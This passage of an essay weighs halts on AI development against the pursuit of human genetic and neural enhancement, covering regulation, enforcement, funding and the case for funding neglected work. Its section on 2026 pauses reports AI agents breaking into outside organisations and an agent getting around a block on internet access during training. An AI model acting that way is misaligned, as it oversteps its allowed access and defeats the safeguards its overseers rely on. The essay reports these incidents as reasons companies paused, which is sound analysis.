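In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It asks governments to protect the privacy of brain data and advises against non-medical use by children and adolescents, whose brains are still developing. The recommendation is not binding, so it will restrain companies only where governments turn it into law.

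### Rules on AI

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Developers must document how they built a model and publish a summary of the data they trained it on. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, they must also notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more.

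These duties make careless development more expensive, but they do not limit how capable a model can be. A company that completes the tests and paperwork can train a larger model every year. The American rules of 2026 are weaker still. On 29 September, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a White House accord, promising internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press reported that Donald Trump vowed at about the same time never to "stifle" AI.

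The rules for the two routes overlap in a few places. The AI Act bans some harmful manipulation that people cannot consciously perceive, and its preamble mentions that brain-machine interfaces could make such manipulation easier. More important for genetics, a limit on training could also cover biological models. Evo 2, a DNA model released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per letter, its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below the European threshold but above the limit of 10²⁴ that MIRI researchers proposed in a draft treaty in 2025. A halt on AI would therefore deprive geneticists of some tools unless it exempted narrow scientific models.

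Even without an exemption, most work on enhancement could continue, because existing models would still run and stem-cell research mostly takes place in dishes. In an earlier example, AI cut the development of strong germline enhancement from ten years to two, so a halt that prevented all of that help would delay it by eight years. If the halt also delayed AGI by 30 years, enhancement would still gain 22 years relative to AGI. Banning every form of embryo editing would slow AI even less, since it would not reduce the supply of chips to AI companies.

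### What inspectors could find

A government can enforce a limit only if it can discover violations. Embryo editing needs little more than a fertility clinic and a good laboratory, and the world found out about He Jiankui's experiment largely because he wanted people to know. But edits can remain detectable in a child's DNA for life. Children normally have about 70 single-letter changes in their DNA that neither parent has, scattered more or less at random. If a laboratory had made 240 edits at sites linked to intelligence, anyone who compared the child's DNA with the parents' would notice. However, few people would want a government to routinely collect the DNA needed for that comparison.

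Embryo selection leaves no such evidence, because every variant comes from the parents. An inspector could check clinic records or payments to the companies that rank embryos, but the child would look like any other. Implants are easier to control, since they require a manufacturer, a surgeon and usually years of technical support. Drugs are probably the hardest to control. Universities, for example, have struggled to stop students from sharing stimulants.

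In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen suggests that dependence on skilled people also protects against abuse. IVF requires ultrasound, drugs, an anaesthetist and a surgeon, and a polygenic score requires data from people of similar ancestry, so a dictator who wanted to impose enhancement would need many professionals to cooperate. One of his readers was less reassured. He expected that if Bulgaria embraced enhancement and Romania banned it, Bulgarians would start treating Romanians as inferior. Benson-Tilsen thinks enhanced children would vary too much to form a distinct group, but the example shows that differences between national rules could cause trouble even if every country enforced its own.

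The largest AI projects are much easier to spot than an enhancement clinic. A few factories, most of them in Taiwan, make nearly all the advanced chips. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of data centres put the largest, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, roughly what 800,000 American homes use on average. An inspector standing outside cannot tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so enforcing a limit on training would also require access to the company's records or monitoring equipment on the chips.

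Limits on computing would also weaken as methods improved. If researchers cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take less than 10²³ about four and a quarter years from now. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and eventually it would apply to ordinary businesses and universities.

Discovering a violation late matters less for enhancement than for AI if the worry is how enhancement would affect AI. Authorities who found an illegally edited newborn would have about 20 years before that child could join an AI laboratory, whereas a developer could copy a secretly trained model around the world the same day. However, discovery after birth is too late for anyone worried about harm to the child.

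### The difference in money

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their planned spending. Some of this spending is for things other than AI, but AI accounts for most of the recent growth.

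The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants on behalf of the investor Jaan Tallinn, set aside $2 million to $4 million in 2026 for "human self-enhancement and empowerment". Four technology companies spending $725 billion a year would spend that amount in one and a half to three minutes. Applications closed on 8 July, and the fund expects to announce the results by the end of November 2026.

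This comparison understates the money going to enhancement. The fund's round is only one source, and Merge Labs alone has raised about $252 million. Companies also buy data centres to sell services, whereas the fund makes grants for research that may never earn anything. A fairer comparison is with the fund's other grants. It expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its 2026 rounds, so enhancement would receive about a tenth, the same as climate change or animal welfare. The fund's total for 2025 was $34.92 million, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025).

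Grants from Tallinn, who made part of his fortune as an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, also show that one donor can try to slow AI and speed up enhancement at the same time. *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026) lists measures Tallinn would like to support, including certificates for large data centres, speed limits on training and a global off switch. The stated aim of the enhancement round is to make people cleverer so that humanity can keep pace with AI.

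Donors who want both still have to choose their projects carefully. Benson-Tilsen, one of the advisers recommending grants in the enhancement round, says he wouldn't support brain emulation unless he changed his mind about its danger. A grant for an implant that relies on an AI company's models would be harder to classify, since it might help that company too.

### Pauses in 2026, and longer ones

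AI companies have paused some of their own work this year. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

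OpenAI went further in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run had got around a block on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and similar work in which its most capable models used tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It also shelved a model planned for release in October.

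These decisions show that a company can stop quickly when its own systems alarm it, but not that the industry can, because each company acted alone. Google announced a new leading model on 30 September, less than a week after OpenAI disclosed its latest pause. According to Semafor, Anthropic had also dropped its pledge to halt development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

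Most proposals for a longer halt would use the time to make AI safer or to reach agreement about it. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called for a pause of at least six months to write shared safety rules. In 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of progress and global cooperation. None of these proposals mentions human enhancement as a use for the time.

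Some advocates of halting AI development, including Yudkowsky and Benson-Tilsen, mention human enhancement. In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen calls a pause or slowdown "the top priority" but does not consider it a lasting solution to the danger.

The halt he needs is far longer than any a company has tried. Even if strong germline enhancement takes only five to ten years to develop, the first enhanced researchers will begin work 26 to 36 years from now. A six-month pause would cover less than 2 per cent of even the shorter wait. Governments would have to maintain a halt through many elections while the computing needed to break it became cheaper.

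The closest precedent is heritable gene editing. After He Jiankui's announcement, leading scientists called for a moratorium on heritable editing but supported laboratory work on embryos and treatments for existing patients, as *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* describes. Most governments have kept to roughly that division. But there was little demand for edited babies, and researchers could continue most of their work. AI companies would have to give up their most valuable product, so the limits on heritable editing are only modest evidence that a halt on AI would last.

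### Whether neglect is a reason to give

Benson-Tilsen argues that enhancement deserves funding partly because so few people work on it. Additional money usually achieves less in a crowded field, where donors have already paid for the best projects. He spent about a decade on alignment research, much of it at MIRI, and now thinks an extra dollar would do more good supporting enhancement or a worldwide ban on AGI research than more alignment work.

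Suppose that every doubling of a field's funding achieves the same amount. If a doubling is worth *B* and the field already receives *x* dollars, an extra dollar is worth an amount proportional to:

*B*/*x*

If alignment receives $400 million a year and strong enhancement $4 million, an extra dollar for enhancement does more good as long as doubling enhancement's funding is worth more than a hundredth as much as doubling alignment's. This gives enhancement a large advantage unless doubling its funding would do almost no good. If nobody is working on a problem, donors may have overlooked it, or they may have examined it and found nothing useful to do.

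Both explanations probably apply to enhancement. Some donors stay away because the subject is associated with eugenics, a reason unrelated to whether the methods would work. Others expect AGI to come first, since enhancement would take 20 years or more. Benson-Tilsen can reasonably call the first group's absence an opportunity, but the second group's absence is evidence against him, though not conclusive.

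It is also hard to say how neglected the work is, because biologists already receive large sums for much of the underlying research. If $400 million of that work would lead to strong enhancement anyway, the hundredfold advantage disappears. Benson-Tilsen has some sympathy for the objection that funders already support the good science, but thinks several areas still lack money. He says he is not a trained biologist, and has offered to pay an expert nominated by a sceptic to evaluate his reasoning. The doubling rule may also be wrong for a small field. If a laboratory needs $50 million to solve the problem of epigenetic marks, $4 million might achieve almost nothing.

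One reader of *New cause area*, who posts as huw, objected that repeatedly discussing anything close to eugenics drives people away from the effective altruism movement and damages its work in poorer countries. AI safety depends heavily on the same donors and volunteers, so promoting enhancement could harm efforts to control AI even though the technologies are separate. Benson-Tilsen replied that parents could use the technology freely without any eugenic policy, but accepted that explaining this to newcomers would take a lot of work.

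Another reader, Tyler Kolota, claimed that a charity working to remove lead from paint can raise IQ for less than a dollar a point. At a dollar a point, $4 million would give four million children one point each. If their scores otherwise followed the usual curve around an average of 100, about 460 more of them would have IQs above 150. The first generation produced by germline enhancement might be no larger than that, which makes lead removal a surprisingly strong rival. Benson-Tilsen called lead removal a fantastic intervention if the figure was right, but pointed out that the same lead can be removed only once. It also could not produce the people he most wants, those with IQs far above 150.

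The neglect of enhancement is therefore a better reason to investigate it than to spend large sums on it. The first few million dollars could pay for sibling studies of polygenic scores, tests of whether laboratory-made eggs carry the right epigenetic marks, and independent reviews of the plans. The results would help show whether *B* is large enough to justify the next $50 million.
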